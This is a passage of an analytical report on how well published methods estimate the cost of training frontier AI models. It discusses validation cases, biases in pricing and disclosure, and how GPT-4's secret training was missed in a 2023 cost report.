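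The table has no row for the multiplier from the final run to all development compute, because the obvious test cases are OPT and BLOOM. Cottier and colleagues based their range of 1.2 to 4 partly on those two models, so the same models can't also confirm it. BLOOM's multiplier of 2.7 is also nearly the same fact as the 37 percent energy share used in the cost test, since 1 ÷ 0.3724 is about 2.7.

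### Why the tested models may mislead

OPT and BLOOM were open projects with small budgets by later standards. Epoch AI's central cost estimate for Grok 4 is about 250 times the cost implied by Meta's log for OPT. OPT and BLOOM were also both trained on A100s, a widely sold chip with a known price. Nobody has tested a cost estimate for a large model trained on Google's own chips, whose price is much less certain.

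Secretive developers differ in ways that could make estimates too high or too low. A company that spends billions on computing may pay less per chip-hour than any public price, which would make estimates based on cloud prices too high. One that needs capacity urgently may pay more, as Anthropic did for short-term capacity in 2026. A secretive developer may also have used long reinforcement learning or a larger teacher model, and an estimate of the final pre-training run would miss the cost of both.

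Two tests are also too few to judge well how reliable the intervals are. If 90% intervals actually contained the true cost only half the time, the true costs in both tests would still fall inside them one time in four.

Companies choose whether to release figures and which ones to release. DeepSeek published a precise cost that made it look efficient, and Amodei gave Sonnet's approximate cost while arguing that DeepSeek's was nothing unusual. An analyst who adjusted a method to fit such disclosures would probably underestimate the cost of runs whose developers prefer not to disclose it.

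The most expensive system in Epoch AI's January 2023 report was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. OpenAI had secretly finished training GPT-4 five months earlier, at an amortized cost that Cottier and colleagues later estimated at $40 million. Epoch AI had warned that the report covered only publicly known systems, but a reader who took Minerva's cost as the highest to date would have underestimated the true maximum by a factor of roughly 12, even when the report came out.
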